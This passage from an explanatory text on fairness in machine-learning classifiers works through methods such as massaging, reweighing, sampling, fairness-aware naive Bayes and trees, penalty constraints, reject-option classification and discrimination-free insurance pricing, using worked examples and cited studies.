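One defence of removing the attribute is that it still ensures equal treatment of people who match on the other attributes. This rules out the crudest discrimination, such as a university's separate cutoffs for men and women, and anyone can confirm it by checking the classifier's inputs. In the salary example, removal also helps the minority employee with four years of education, who actually earns €28,000. The model without ethnicity predicts €34,000, the same as for equally educated majority colleagues.

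How much the twin test protects people depends on the features. A classifier that accepts husbands and rejects wives passes the test as long as "sex" is not among its inputs, but hardly any woman has the same record as a man it accepts. The more such features a classifier uses, the fewer people the test protects. The rugby classifier's flaw is subtler, because it does treat men and women who leave out rugby alike, rejecting 20 such men and 80 such women. Rugby counts in an applicant's favour only because men mention it more often and the employer preferred men, so the rule carries the old preference forward even though it is the same for everyone.

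Legislators and courts have not always considered equal treatment in this narrow sense sufficient. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984 also covers worse treatment because of a characteristic that people of one sex generally have, so Kamiran and Calders conclude that deleting the column for sex would not satisfy it. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a lawsuit against a large consultancy that turned down job candidates with criminal records. The firm did not use race, but criminal records and race were correlated in its data. According to their account, the court found the decisions discriminatory and considered past convictions irrelevant to the screening.

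## How can the training data be corrected?

A developer who does not trust the training data can change it before training. Kamiran and Calders describe four ways to do this. Suppression deletes columns, massaging changes labels, reweighing gives some people more weight than others, and sampling duplicates some people and leaves others out. The developer then trains a classifier on the changed data as usual. Massaging, reweighing and sampling are meant to bring the acceptance gap in the training data to zero. They require the sensitive attribute when the data is being corrected, but the finished classifier can work without it.

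### Suppression

Suppression removes the sensitive attribute and the features most strongly correlated with it. Kamiran and Calders treat it as a simple baseline that the other methods should beat. They first removed only the sensitive attribute from four data sets and trained a decision tree on each. The table shows the acceptance gap in the trees' predictions, in percentage points.

| Data | Gap with the sensitive attribute | Gap without it |
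|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census Income (the Adult data) | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes (American communities) | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Removal halved the gap in the Dutch data but barely changed it in the other datasets. Deleting more columns reduces the gap further but also lowers accuracy, because a feature correlated with sex may be useful for other reasons. In the example of the ten job applicants, job type would be the column to delete. Without it, a classifier could no longer reject everyone who applied for a job in education, but it also couldn't consider how many posts there were in each field.

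Suppression makes most sense when one or two columns carry nearly all the information about the sensitive attribute and matter little to the decision.

### Massaging

Massaging turns some women's rejections into acceptances and the same number of men's acceptances into rejections, so the total number of acceptances stays the same. Each such pair of changes raises the women's acceptance rate by 1/women and lowers the men's by 1/men. Together these come to total/(women × men), so the number of pairs needed to close the gap is

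M = gap × women × men / total.

For the ten applicants, M is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, so one woman's label has to change to "+" and one man's to "−".

To choose whose labels to change, Kamiran and Calders train a ranker, a model that scores people by how likely they are to belong to the positive class. They use a naive Bayes model, which treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence. Among the rejected women, applicant 7 has the highest score, 40%, and the other two have 2% each. Among the accepted men, applicant 4 has the lowest score, 69%. Massaging therefore changes applicant 7's label to positive and applicant 4's to negative, leaving three of the five men and three of the five women with a positive label.

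The ranker learned from the same biased table, so it is biased too. It gives applicant 10 a score of 93%, while applicants 1 and 3, the men with identical entries, get 98%. This gap matters less because massaging compares women only with women and men only with men. But massaging assumes that the ranker puts the people within each sex in roughly the right order. Applicants 6 and 9 have university degrees and applicant 7 does not, but the ranker ranks applicant 7 above them, partly because only one of the four graduates in the table got a job.

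Changing the labels of people near the borderline should reduce accuracy only slightly, because those labels were the least certain. It also fits the model of bias described by Žliobaitė and colleagues, in which a prejudiced decision maker changes the outcome only for candidates close to the threshold. If an employer instead turned away the strongest women, massaging would correct the wrong labels.

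Massaging changes more labels in a larger dataset. In 2009, Calders and his co-authors used a sample of Census Income with 5,421 women and 10,860 men. A high income was the positive label, and the gap was 19.13 percentage points. Here M is about 692, so massaging changes about 1,384 labels, or 8.5% of the total. Kamiran and Calders prove that this is the fewest changes that can remove the gap while keeping the number of positive labels the same.

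Closing one gap can widen another. Applicant 7 is a native, and applicant 4 was the only non-native who got a job. Swapping their labels gives all six natives a positive label and all four non-natives a negative one, so the gap by ethnicity rises from 58 percentage points to 100. A classifier trained on the massaged table could get every label right by accepting all natives and rejecting all non-natives. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) warn more generally that removing gender discrimination may introduce discrimination by age.

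Massaging suits cases where the labels are opinions and a small gap between groups matters more than a slight gain in accuracy. It works with any learning algorithm but requires choosing a ranker.

### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every label alone and gives each person a weight. A person with sensitive attribute s and label c gets the weight

W(s, c) = expected frequency / actual frequency = P(s) · P(c) / P(s and c).

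The expected frequency is how common the combination would be if the label were independent of the sensitive attribute. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of applicants got a job, so the expected frequency of accepted women is 30%. Their actual frequency is 20%, so their weight is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. By the same calculation, rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and rejected men 2.

These weights close the gap. The two accepted women count for 2 × 1.5 = 3 people and the three rejected women for 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2, so the women's weighted acceptance rate is 3/5, or 60%. The four accepted men count for 4 × 0.75 = 3 and the rejected man for 2, which also gives 60%. The rates match because the weights make the share of each combination of group and class equal to P(s) · P(c), so the acceptance rate in every group becomes P(+), the rate in the whole dataset.

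The learning algorithm then penalizes mistakes more for people with larger weights. Misclassifying an accepted woman counts twice as much as misclassifying an accepted man.

Reweighing completely corrects the data in the rugby example, in which an employer hired 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Hired men and rejected women get a weight of 5/7, while rejected men and hired women get 5/3. Among the applicants who mention rugby, the 56 hired men count as 40 and the six hired women as 10. The 24 rejected men also count as 40, and the 14 rejected women as 10. The weighted hiring rate is therefore 50% whether or not applicants mention rugby, so rugby doesn't help a classifier trained on the weighted data predict who was hired.

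Reweighing needs no ranker and doesn't require guessing which individual labels are wrong. But it gives the same weight to everyone with the same sex and label, so a woman who narrowly missed a job counts as much as one who had no chance of getting it. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods against bias, describes reweighing as effectively independent of the model, as long as the model can take weights. With such a model, reweighing is the natural choice for a developer who doesn't want to alter anyone's record.

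### Sampling

Sampling is for algorithms that cannot take weights. It builds a new table in which each combination of sex and label has its expected size. The ten applicants include two accepted women, three rejected women, four accepted men and one rejected man. The expected numbers are three accepted and two rejected for each sex, so the new table needs one more accepted woman, one fewer rejected woman, one fewer accepted man and one more rejected man.

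Uniform sampling chooses at random whom to duplicate or leave out. It does by sampling what reweighing does with weights, but it adds some noise, because a small dataset may lose an informative person. Preferential sampling uses a ranker, as massaging does, to pick the people nearest the borderline. It duplicates the accepted women with the lowest scores and the rejected men with the highest, and it drops the rejected women with the highest scores and the accepted men with the lowest. The table below shows three of the methods applied to the ten applicants, with the scores from Kamiran and Calders's ranker.

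| Applicant | Sex | Score | Original label | Label after massaging | Weight in reweighing | Copies in preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 98% | + | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | Man | 89% | + | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | Man | 98% | + | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | Man | 69% | + | − | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | Man | 30% | − | − | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Woman | 2% | − | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | Woman | 40% | − | + | 0.67 | 0 |
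| 8 | Woman | 76% | + | + | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | Woman | 2% | − | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | Woman | 93% | + | + | 1.5 | 1 |

Preferential sampling drops the same two people whose labels massaging changes. Every label in the new table is therefore genuine, but the table lacks the two cases most likely to show the bias. Ethnicity again predicts every remaining label. Preferential sampling is a reasonable choice for someone who wants an effect like massaging's without inventing labels.

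### Experiments on real data

In one of the 2009 experiments on census records, massaging reduced the gap in a classifier's predictions from 16.76 to 4.98 points. Kamiran and Calders later ran a larger comparison on 48,842 people from the Census Income dataset. They combined five kinds of preprocessing (massaging with two different rankers, reweighing, and the two kinds of sampling) with five learners: naive Bayes, a decision tree, and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a person from the one, three or seven most similar people in the training data.

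Kamiran and Calders used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. They corrected only the nine training parts and left the test labels unchanged, so a method could not score well merely by changing the labels it was tested against.

Preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.93 to 0.11 points for the classifier with seven neighbours. For the decision tree, it reduced the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. That loss is small but not trivial, because predicting a low income for everybody already gives about 76% accuracy. Some of the loss may come from the tree no longer repeating unfair decisions.

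Massaging and preferential sampling generally gave the best balance of a small gap and high accuracy. Reweighing and uniform sampling left larger gaps, though reweighing kept accuracy high. Almost every combination beat suppression. The results were similar for the Dutch census and Communities and Crimes, where gaps of around 40 points fell considerably with little loss of accuracy.

The choice of learner made a large difference. Kamiran and Calders massaged the census data, trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on it, and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 19. Accuracy and the gap both rose with the number of neighbours. With one neighbour, a new person simply gets the label of the nearest person in the data, even if that label was changed, whereas with 19, the unchanged labels nearby can outvote the changed one. Kamiran and Calders therefore recommend learners that are sensitive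 to small changes in the data, such as decision trees, when a small gap is the priority, and more stable learners when accuracy matters more.

### Why corrected data do not guarantee a corrected classifier

Kamiran and Calders reason that a classifier trained on data without discrimination is likely to discriminate less. But Kamiran and colleagues concede in the 2013 chapter that preprocessing gives no guarantee about the final classifier.

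Reweighing can go wrong. Suppose a developer reweighs the ten applicants, which brings the gap to zero, and then trains a classifier that uses only the job type. The weighted numbers are as follows.

| Job type | Weighted acceptances | Weighted rejections | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 3.75 | 0 | + |
| Healthcare | 2.25 | 2 | + |
| Education | 0 | 2 | − |

The classifier accepts everyone except the applicants for education jobs, which is the rule the original data also suggested. It still accepts all five men and only two of the five women, a gap of 60 percentage points, although the training data have no gap.

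Healthcare balances the weighted data because the men there now do badly (0.75 acceptances to 2 rejections) and the only woman does well, which offsets the women's rejections in education. But a classifier that uses only the job type can't distinguish men from women within healthcare, so it can't pick up this offsetting pattern. In the rugby example, by contrast, the feature made no difference among applicants of the same sex, and reweighing removed its influence altogether. If a feature does make a difference within each sex and is also more common in one of them, part of the gap can survive.

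Massaging does a little better here. With the changed labels, the most accurate rule based on job type is to accept only board applicants, which leaves a gap of 40 points. In both cases, the classifier also has to turn mixed evidence into a yes or no, which can enlarge a small difference in the data. A developer therefore has to measure the gap again after training, on uncorrected records.

### Do the resulting classifiers pass the twin test?

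Classifiers trained on corrected data pass the twin test if the developer withholds the sensitive attribute at prediction time, as Kamiran and Calders intend. They also tried letting the classifier use sex when making predictions, and got similar accuracy and a similar gap, but such a classifier can fail the twin test. If a developer trains on the reweighted applicants with both sex and job type, the most accurate rule rejects men who apply for healthcare jobs and accepts women who do. The gap falls to 20 points, compared with 60 for the classifier that doesn't see sex, but applicant 5 could complain that a woman with his record would have got the job.

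Passing the test this way may achieve little. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use the sensitive attribute in training but hide it from the finished classifier. If that attribute is sex, the classifier can accept more women only by favouring people whose other attributes are typical of women.

They demonstrate this with invented hiring data in which the employer considered only work experience. On average, men had about 11 years of experience and women about 5, and women had longer hair. A method that penalises the gap in hiring rates during training made the rates nearly equal by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost the job because their hair was short, and some long-haired men gained one. A man and a woman with the same hair and the same experience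 still got the same decision.

Lipton and colleagues did not test massaging or reweighing in this experiment, so it doesn't show how often those methods have the same effect. But they could have it for a similar reason. When promoted women have features that are common among women, a learner may start to give those features positive weight, whether or not they are relevant to the job.

### Does relabelling falsify the data?

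After massaging, applicant 7 is labelled as hired in the training table and applicant 4 as rejected. Both labels are false, and Kamiran and Calders themselves call the method "rather intrusive". One could reply that the false labels exist only in a working copy and the employer can keep the original file.

A better reply is that the original labels may be wrong too. They correctly record what the employer did, but they may be full of errors as a record of whom the employer should have hired, which is what matters for future decisions. If the employer did favour men, the massaged table may be a more accurate record of whom it should have hired.

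This defence is stronger for the table as a whole than for any one applicant. Massaging uses no evidence that the employer wronged applicant 7. The gap is the reason for changing some woman's label, and hers is chosen because it is the least disruptive to change. Kamiran and colleagues contrast this with a proposal by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, who look for people whose most similar counterparts in the other group fared significantly better, and keep changing labels until all are consistent. Kamiran and colleagues think the result is probably preferable legally, but doubt that it is suitable for learning a classifier without discrimination.

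The defence fails when the labels are objective. A bank that massages its repayment records trains its classifier on data that falsely show some defaulters as having repaid. The bank may have good reasons for wanting equal acceptance rates, but changing the labels to get them is a policy choice, and the bank shouldn't describe it as correcting the data.

This objection also applies to reweighing, though less strongly. Reweighing changes no entries, but it makes the algorithm learn from a population that never existed, in which applicant 5 counts as two rejected men. Žliobaitė and colleagues developed local versions of massaging and sampling to avoid removing differences that have a legitimate explanation.

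### Reweighing in recent comparisons

Recent researchers test reweighing more often than the other methods described here. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compared it with three later ways of changing the training data. On Census Income, reweighing reduced the gap in the labels from 19.5 points to zero and left all 11,687 positive labels in place. The formula for the weights guarantees this result, but reweighing still compares well with a rival method that re-encodes the data to hide group membership. That method closed the gap in German Credit by labelling all 1,000 applicants good risks.

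Oldfield and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and tried 99 cutoffs for a positive prediction. Reweighing reduced the acceptance gap across the cutoffs but did not eliminate it, and accuracy was about the same as without reweighing.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, ran a harder test by training classifiers mainly on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Across four data sets and three kinds of classifier, reweighing was the most stable of the three preprocessing methods. It was best at reducing the acceptance gap and did much less to reduce differences in error rates between groups. It also lowered accuracy somewhat, and methods that adjust the predictions of a finished model tended to offer a better compromise between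 accuracy and fairness.

Kamiran and Calders's weights depend only on counts in the data, so there is no reason to expect them to be the best for every learner. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to look for better ones. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, trains a model with each, keeps the sets that give the best accuracy and fairness, and recombines and alters them to produce the next generation. On eleven data sets, the evolved weights could give better compromises between accuracy and fairness than either Kamiran and Calders's weights or equal ones. The advantage was clearest when the aim was to reduce the acceptance gap. However, the developer has to train a great many models to find the evolved weights, while Kamiran and Calders's take four divisions.

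The study most critical of reweighing is *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026). It simulated a medical condition that is more common in one group than in another, with every case correctly recorded, and repeated the simulation 3,000 times. In one version, the condition affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority. Reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between the groups, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the share of the minority's real cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in miss rates between the groups shrank, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.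 Results were similar for all six classifiers.

Ionescu and colleagues explain this with a formula for a logistic regression that includes group membership. Such a model predicts log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that someone has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. Reweighing shifts the log-odds of everyone in group g by

logit P(+) − logit P(+ | g),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). This moves every group towards the overall rate. The majority largely determines that rate, so the minority has further to move. Here the minority's log-odds fall by about 0.26 and the majority's rise by about 0.08, which makes a change of 0.34 in the difference between them. In the simulation, however, two people with the same features and different groups differed by 0.7. The weights correct only for the difference in overall rates, which is smaller, and this helps explain why about half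 of the gap remained.

Whether such a shift does harm depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth. If the condition is more common in a minority and doctors record it accurately, reweighing lowers the predicted risk for women in that minority, and more of them may go without care. If doctors instead screen these women less often, the records contain too few of their cases, and reweighing raises their predicted risk, which may correct part of the error. The weights are calculated the same way in both situations, from the recorded numbers alone.

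## How can the learning algorithm or the finished model be corrected instead?

Correcting the training data does not guarantee a small gap in the classifier's decisions, so other methods build this aim into the learning algorithm or change the decisions of a finished model. Kamiran and colleagues see an advantage in correcting a finished model, because the developer can keep adjusting it until the gap on a separate set of cases is zero. But each type of model needs its own method, whereas any algorithm can learn from massaged data.

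### Three naive Bayes methods

In 2010, Calders and Verwer proposed three ways to change naive Bayes, the type of model that Kamiran and Calders used as a ranker. One of them adjusts probabilities until the gap closes. For a person in group s with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the classifier computes the odds of a positive label:

odds = P(+ | s)/P(− | s) × P(x₁ | +)/P(x₁ | −) × P(x₂ | +)/P(x₂ | −) × …

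It accepts the person if the odds are at least 1. The first fraction reflects how often people in the group succeed. Each of the others measures how much more common a feature is among successful people than among unsuccessful ones.

The method changes only P(+ | s). Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, set out the steps:

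1. Classify everyone in the training data and measure the acceptance gap. Stop if it is no longer above zero.
2. If the classifier accepts fewer people than the original decisions did, raise P(+ | b) slightly, where b is the disadvantaged group.
3. Otherwise, lower P(+ | w) slightly, where w is the advantaged group.
4. Return to step 1.

Consider again the employer who hired 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Of the people hired, 62% mentioned rugby, compared with 38% of those rejected. Mentioning rugby therefore multiplies the odds by 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, and leaving it out divides them by the same number. The steps then produce these results:

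| Stage | P(+) for men | P(+) for women | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% | 100 | 0 |
| Men without rugby drop out | just under 62% | 30% | 80 | 0 |
| Women with rugby come in | just under 62% | 38% | 80 | 20 |
| Men with rugby drop out | just under 38% | 38% | 0 | 20 |

When women who mention rugby apply, the classifier accepts everyone who mentions rugby and nobody else. It passes the twin test because it treats a man and a woman with the same application alike. But men's and women's acceptance rates still differ by 60 percentage points, so the adjustment continues until the classifier rejects men who mention rugby and accepts women who do.

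The final result is absurd because the only feature gives 80 men the same odds, so they drop out together. With more features, they would drop out a few at a time, but the conflict with the twin test would remain. If men still do better when P(+) is the same for both sexes, closing the gap requires a higher P(+) for women. A man can then lose a place that a woman with his record would get.

Another of Calders and Verwer's methods trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and balances the two with the same steps. As Allgood, Ehrlich and colleagues describe in *That's Not Fair*, the classifier then uses the model for each person's own group. Separate models can stop a feature from acting as a proxy. In the rugby example, 80% of both the hired and the rejected men mentioned rugby, so the men's model gives it no weight. The women's model gives it none either. But the two models can give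 different predictions for a man and a woman with identical features, like the university's different cutoffs for men and women.

*Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Boulitsakis-Logothetis, 2022) extends this method to any number of groups, such as several ethnicities or combinations of ethnicity and sex. At each step, the algorithm raises the probability for the group with the lowest acceptance rate or lowers it for the group with the highest. It lowers the probability only for groups the user has marked as privileged, because otherwise a minority with a high acceptance rate could lose places to make the rates equal.

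Calders and Verwer's remaining method adds a hidden variable for the label that each person would have received without discrimination. The data don't include this label, so the algorithm infers it using expectation maximization, a standard procedure for models with hidden variables. The procedure starts with a guess about the model's probabilities. It then estimates how likely each person is to have a positive hidden label, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats these two steps until the probabilities barely change.

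Inferring hidden, unbiased labels is attractive in principle because it tries to undo the discrimination instead of just equalizing the results. However, the accuracy of those labels depends on the assumptions about how discrimination entered the data. If the unbiased label is assumed to be independent of sex, the model will attribute a real difference in qualifications between men and women to discrimination.

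Kamishima and colleagues found that the balanced separate models offered a better compromise between accuracy and fairness than the other fairness-aware classifiers they tested. On the Adult data, however, Kamiran and colleagues found that their own methods outperformed a naive Bayes model by Calders and Verwer. When Allgood and colleagues tried the probability adjustment and the separate models on seven data sets, fairness tended to improve, but the amount varied by data set.

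### Decision trees

A decision tree repeatedly splits people into smaller sets, and each final set, or leaf, gets one label. To choose a split, the algorithm can use Gini impurity, which for a set with a share p of positive labels is

1 − p² − (1 − p)².

A group's impurity is zero if everyone in it has the same label and 0.5 if half the labels are positive. An ordinary decision-tree algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the average impurity, weighting each branch by its size.

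*Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) changed this criterion to include how well a split separates the groups defined by the sensitive attribute. A good split separates the positive from the negative labels while leaving men and women mixed. One way to combine the two aims is to subtract the reduction in impurity for sex from the reduction for the label. This gives the following scores for the ten job applicants.

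| Split | Reduction for label | Reduction for sex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education job or not | 0.309 | 0.214 | 0.094 |
| Board job or not | 0.213 | 0.083 | 0.130 |
| Native or not | 0.163 | 0 | 0.163 |
| University degree or not | 0.163 | 0 | 0.163 |

An ordinary algorithm would split first on education jobs, which separate the labels best. With the changed criterion, the first split is on ethnicity or a university degree, which are equally common among the men and women in the table. Stopping after either split gives a tree with no gap between the sexes and eight correct labels out of ten. But the ethnicity tree rejects every non-native and the degree tree rejects every graduate, so the method can still produce rules nobody would want.

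The gap can also return as the tree grows. After splitting by ethnicity, the algorithm can isolate applicant 7 by her job in education and applicant 4 by his high-school diploma. Both splits still have a positive score, and the resulting tree reproduces all ten original labels, including their gap of 40 points. This may help explain why Kamiran and colleagues found, to their surprise, that changing the splits alone did not reduce the gap much on the Adult data.

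They had more success relabelling leaves after training. For each leaf, the algorithm calculates how much the gap and the accuracy would fall if the leaf's label changed. It relabels the leaf with the largest reduction in the gap for each point of accuracy lost, then repeats until the gap is small enough. Suppose a tree has one leaf for each job type and rejects only the applicants for education jobs, which gives it a gap of 60 points.

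| Leaf | Men | Women | Current label | Reduction in gap | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 | 1 | + | 40 points | 40 points |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | + | 20 points | 10 points |
| Education | 0 | 3 | − | 60 points | 30 points |

Relabelling either the healthcare leaf or the education leaf reduces discrimination by two points for each point of accuracy lost. Relabelling the education leaf closes the gap in one step, but the tree then accepts all ten applicants, so an employer with only six posts could not use it. The ratio does not reflect how many people the tree accepts.

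Relabelling the tree's leaves reduced the gap on the Adult data from 16.65 points to zero, and Kamiran and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as reasonably high. The relabelled tree still passes the twin test as long as none of its splits uses sex.

### Penalties and constraints

Many learning algorithms choose the model that minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. A developer can add a penalty for dependence on the sensitive attribute. In 2012, Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues did this for logistic regression with a method they called the prejudice remover. It minimizes

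loss + ηR + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights).

Here η controls how much fairness matters, and the last term discourages extreme weights. R is the mutual information between the label y and the sensitive attribute s:

R = Σ P(y, s) · ln [P(y, s) / (P(y) · P(s))].

The sum runs over all combinations of label and group. R is zero when the label and the group are independent. It is about 0.09 for the labels of the ten applicants.

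The original version calculates R from the model's probabilities, but a developer usually turns those into decisions by accepting anyone with a probability of at least 50%. Kamishima and colleagues use an invented model to show that this cutoff can bring back a difference between groups. In their model, 40% of the people in each group have a positive label, and the only feature is a yes-or-no one. In the protected group, 50% of the people with a positive label have the feature, as do 20% of the others. In the unprotected group, the corresponding shares are 40% and 30%.

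The feature then implies a 62.5% chance of a positive label in the protected group but a 47% chance in the unprotected group. The usual cutoff accepts the 32% of the protected group who have the feature and nobody in the unprotected group. The average probability is 40% in both groups, so the penalty is zero.

In 2017 Kamishima and colleagues changed the penalty to use the model's actual decisions, and reported that fairness improved drastically. They think Calders and Verwer's separate models succeeded for the same reason, because the balancing steps measure the gap in actual decisions. The new penalty is harder to minimize, since a tiny change in a weight can flip a decision or change nothing, so the algorithm can no longer follow the penalty's slope to find better weights.

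Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, avoid this difficulty by limiting a smoother quantity. A linear classifier draws a boundary between the people it accepts and those it rejects. Let d(xᵢ) be person i's distance from the boundary, positive on the accepted side and negative on the other. Let zᵢ be 1 or 0 depending on the person's group, and let z̄ be its average. Their algorithm minimizes the loss subject to

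−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ) ≤ c,

where N is the number of people. The expression in the middle is the covariance between group and distance. A smaller c forces the average distances of the two groups closer together. The method works for several sensitive attributes at once, and the finished classifier needs none of them.

Zafar and colleagues report that their method gives fine control over fairness, often with a small drop in accuracy. They also offer a version that minimizes the covariance while allowing the loss to rise by at most a chosen percentage. A company could use this version to find the least unequal classifier that still meets its business needs.

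But equal average distances do not imply equal acceptance rates. Suppose five men have distances 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and five women have −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier accepts four men and one woman. A developer who uses this constraint still has to measure the acceptance gap. The constraint may also reward irrelevant features that are typical of women, like other methods that train for equal rates but hide the sensitive attribute from the classifier.

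### Changing decisions near the boundary

Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed a simpler correction, reject-option classification, in 2012. It leaves the model unchanged and alters decisions where the predicted probability of a positive label is closest to 0.5. The developer chooses a number τ between 0.5 and 1. The classifier then accepts members of the disadvantaged group whose predicted probability is at least 1 − τ and members of the advantaged group whose predicted probability is at least τ, and rejects everyone else.

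Kamiran and Calders's ranker gave each of the ten applicants a score, and with the usual cutoff of 50%, four men and two women get a job. If τ is 0.7, women need at least 30% and men at least 70%. Applicant 7, a woman with 40%, now gets a job and applicant 4, a man with 69%, does not, which leaves three men and three women. Massaging changed the labels of the same two people, but this method leaves the training data unchanged.

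Kamishima and colleagues explain that using different cutoffs amounts to weighting mistakes differently for women and men. With τ at 0.7, rejecting a woman who should have a positive label counts as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as accepting a woman who should not. For men, the ratio is reversed. Like massaging, the method makes most sense if prejudice mainly affected borderline candidates. Kamishima and colleagues also let the two cutoffs vary independently, and again got much fairer results when they chose the cutoffs by looking at actual decisions.

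The developer can see exactly whose decisions change and by how much the cutoffs for men and women differ. A rejected man with a score of 60% can see this too, and can point out that a woman with the same score would have got the job.

### Averaging out the sensitive attribute

The methods so far mostly aim at the acceptance gap. A different approach aims to stop features from standing in for the sensitive attribute. The developer trains a model f(x, s) with the sensitive attribute included. To make a prediction for a new person, the developer calculates the model's answer for every value of s and takes the average:

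g(x) = Σ f(x, s) · P(s).

The sum runs over the groups, and P(s) is the share of the whole population in group s. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this formula for statistical profiling in 2011. Mathias Lindholm and colleagues later developed it for insurance, where they call the result the "discrimination-free price".

To see what it changes, compare it with simply leaving out s. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show that the best prediction without s is also an average:

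Σ f(x, s) · P(s | x).

The only difference is in the weights. Here the weights are P(s | x), which depends on x, so x acts as a proxy for s. Replacing P(s | x) with P(s) gives everyone the same weights.

For example, among the eight employees with salaries of 20 + 2x + 8s thousand euros, three of the four with four years of education belong to the majority, but only one of the four with none does. Half of all eight belong to the majority.

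| Years of education | Prediction without ethnicity | Prediction with ethnicity averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ¾ × 36 + ¼ × 28 = 34 | ½ × 36 + ½ × 28 = 32 |
| 0 | ¼ × 28 + ¾ × 20 = 22 | ½ × 28 + ½ × 20 = 24 |

The averaged model values four years of education at €8,000, which is €2,000 a year, as in the true equation. The model without ethnicity values them at €12,000. But averaging also lowers the prediction for an educated minority employee from €34,000 to €32,000, so it does not simply favour the minority.

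The averaged predictions are €30,000 for the average majority employee and €26,000 for the average minority employee. The €4,000 difference is due entirely to education. If a bank lends to anyone with a predicted salary of at least €30,000, it accepts three of the four majority employees and one of the four minority employees. The acceptance gap is 50 percentage points, the same as with the model that leaves out ethnicity. With only one feature, correcting its weight may change the predictions without changing who gets a loan.

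In the rugby example, averaging does change the decisions. The model that uses sex gives every man a 70% chance and every woman a 30% chance. Averaging these gives everyone 50%, whether or not they play rugby, so the employer needs another basis for choosing.

Lindholm and colleagues do not consider the remaining gap a flaw. They imagine two insurers that use the same feature to predict claims, but only among the first insurer's customers is the feature slightly correlated with a protected attribute. Requiring prices to be independent of the attribute would forbid only the first insurer from using the feature, even though the feature predicts claims equally well for both. This argument is good if the feature is a legitimate basis for prices, but weaker if the feature itself reflects past discrimination, such as unequal access to education.

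Averaging also requires f(x, s) to be reliable for combinations of x and s that may hardly exist. If one of the features is "husband", the model has to predict the outcome for a woman listed as a husband. The developer must therefore exclude such features or accept that some predictions rest on almost no evidence. The averaged prices may also not add up to the expected claims. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats P(s) as the most natural choice of weights but allows others, including weights that make the prices correct on average.

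Insurers may also lack reliable data on the sensitive attribute. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to cases where they have only a privatized version of it. One simple way to privatize an answer is to replace it at random with a known probability. Suppose customers in two equally large groups have average claims of €600 and €400, and each customer's recorded group has a 20% chance of being wrong. The recorded groups then have averages of €560 and €440, so the difference shrinks from €200 to €120, or 0.6 times its true size. An insurer that knows the error rate can recover the true difference without knowing which records are wrong.

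A newer proposal, *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), compares its own premium with the averaged one in an example where men have higher expected claims than women. Over much of the range of riskiness, both premiums lie between the best estimates for men and women. But the new premium rises more steeply with riskiness and, for very risky customers, exceeds even the best estimate for men, so a very risky woman could pay more than the model's best estimate for an equally risky man. Removing the influence of sex is therefore not enough to determine what everyone should pay.

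### Which methods use the sensitive attribute for new people?

Kamiran and Calders wanted the finished classifier to work without the sensitive attribute. Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes methods do not follow this rule, and neither does the method Kamiran developed with Karim and Zhang. The original prejudice remover also uses the attribute, because it learns separate weights for each group, but Kamishima's team had not adopted the rule.

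Verwer and Calders (2013) acknowledge in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models* that all three naive Bayes methods can be seen as forms of positive discrimination. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless list Calders and Verwer's approach among those that avoid "disparate treatment", which they define as basing decisions partly on a person's sensitive attribute. This listing is hard to reconcile with a classifier that uses different models for men and women.

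In the table below, S is the sensitive attribute. The answers for decision trees assume that the developer does not allow splits on S.

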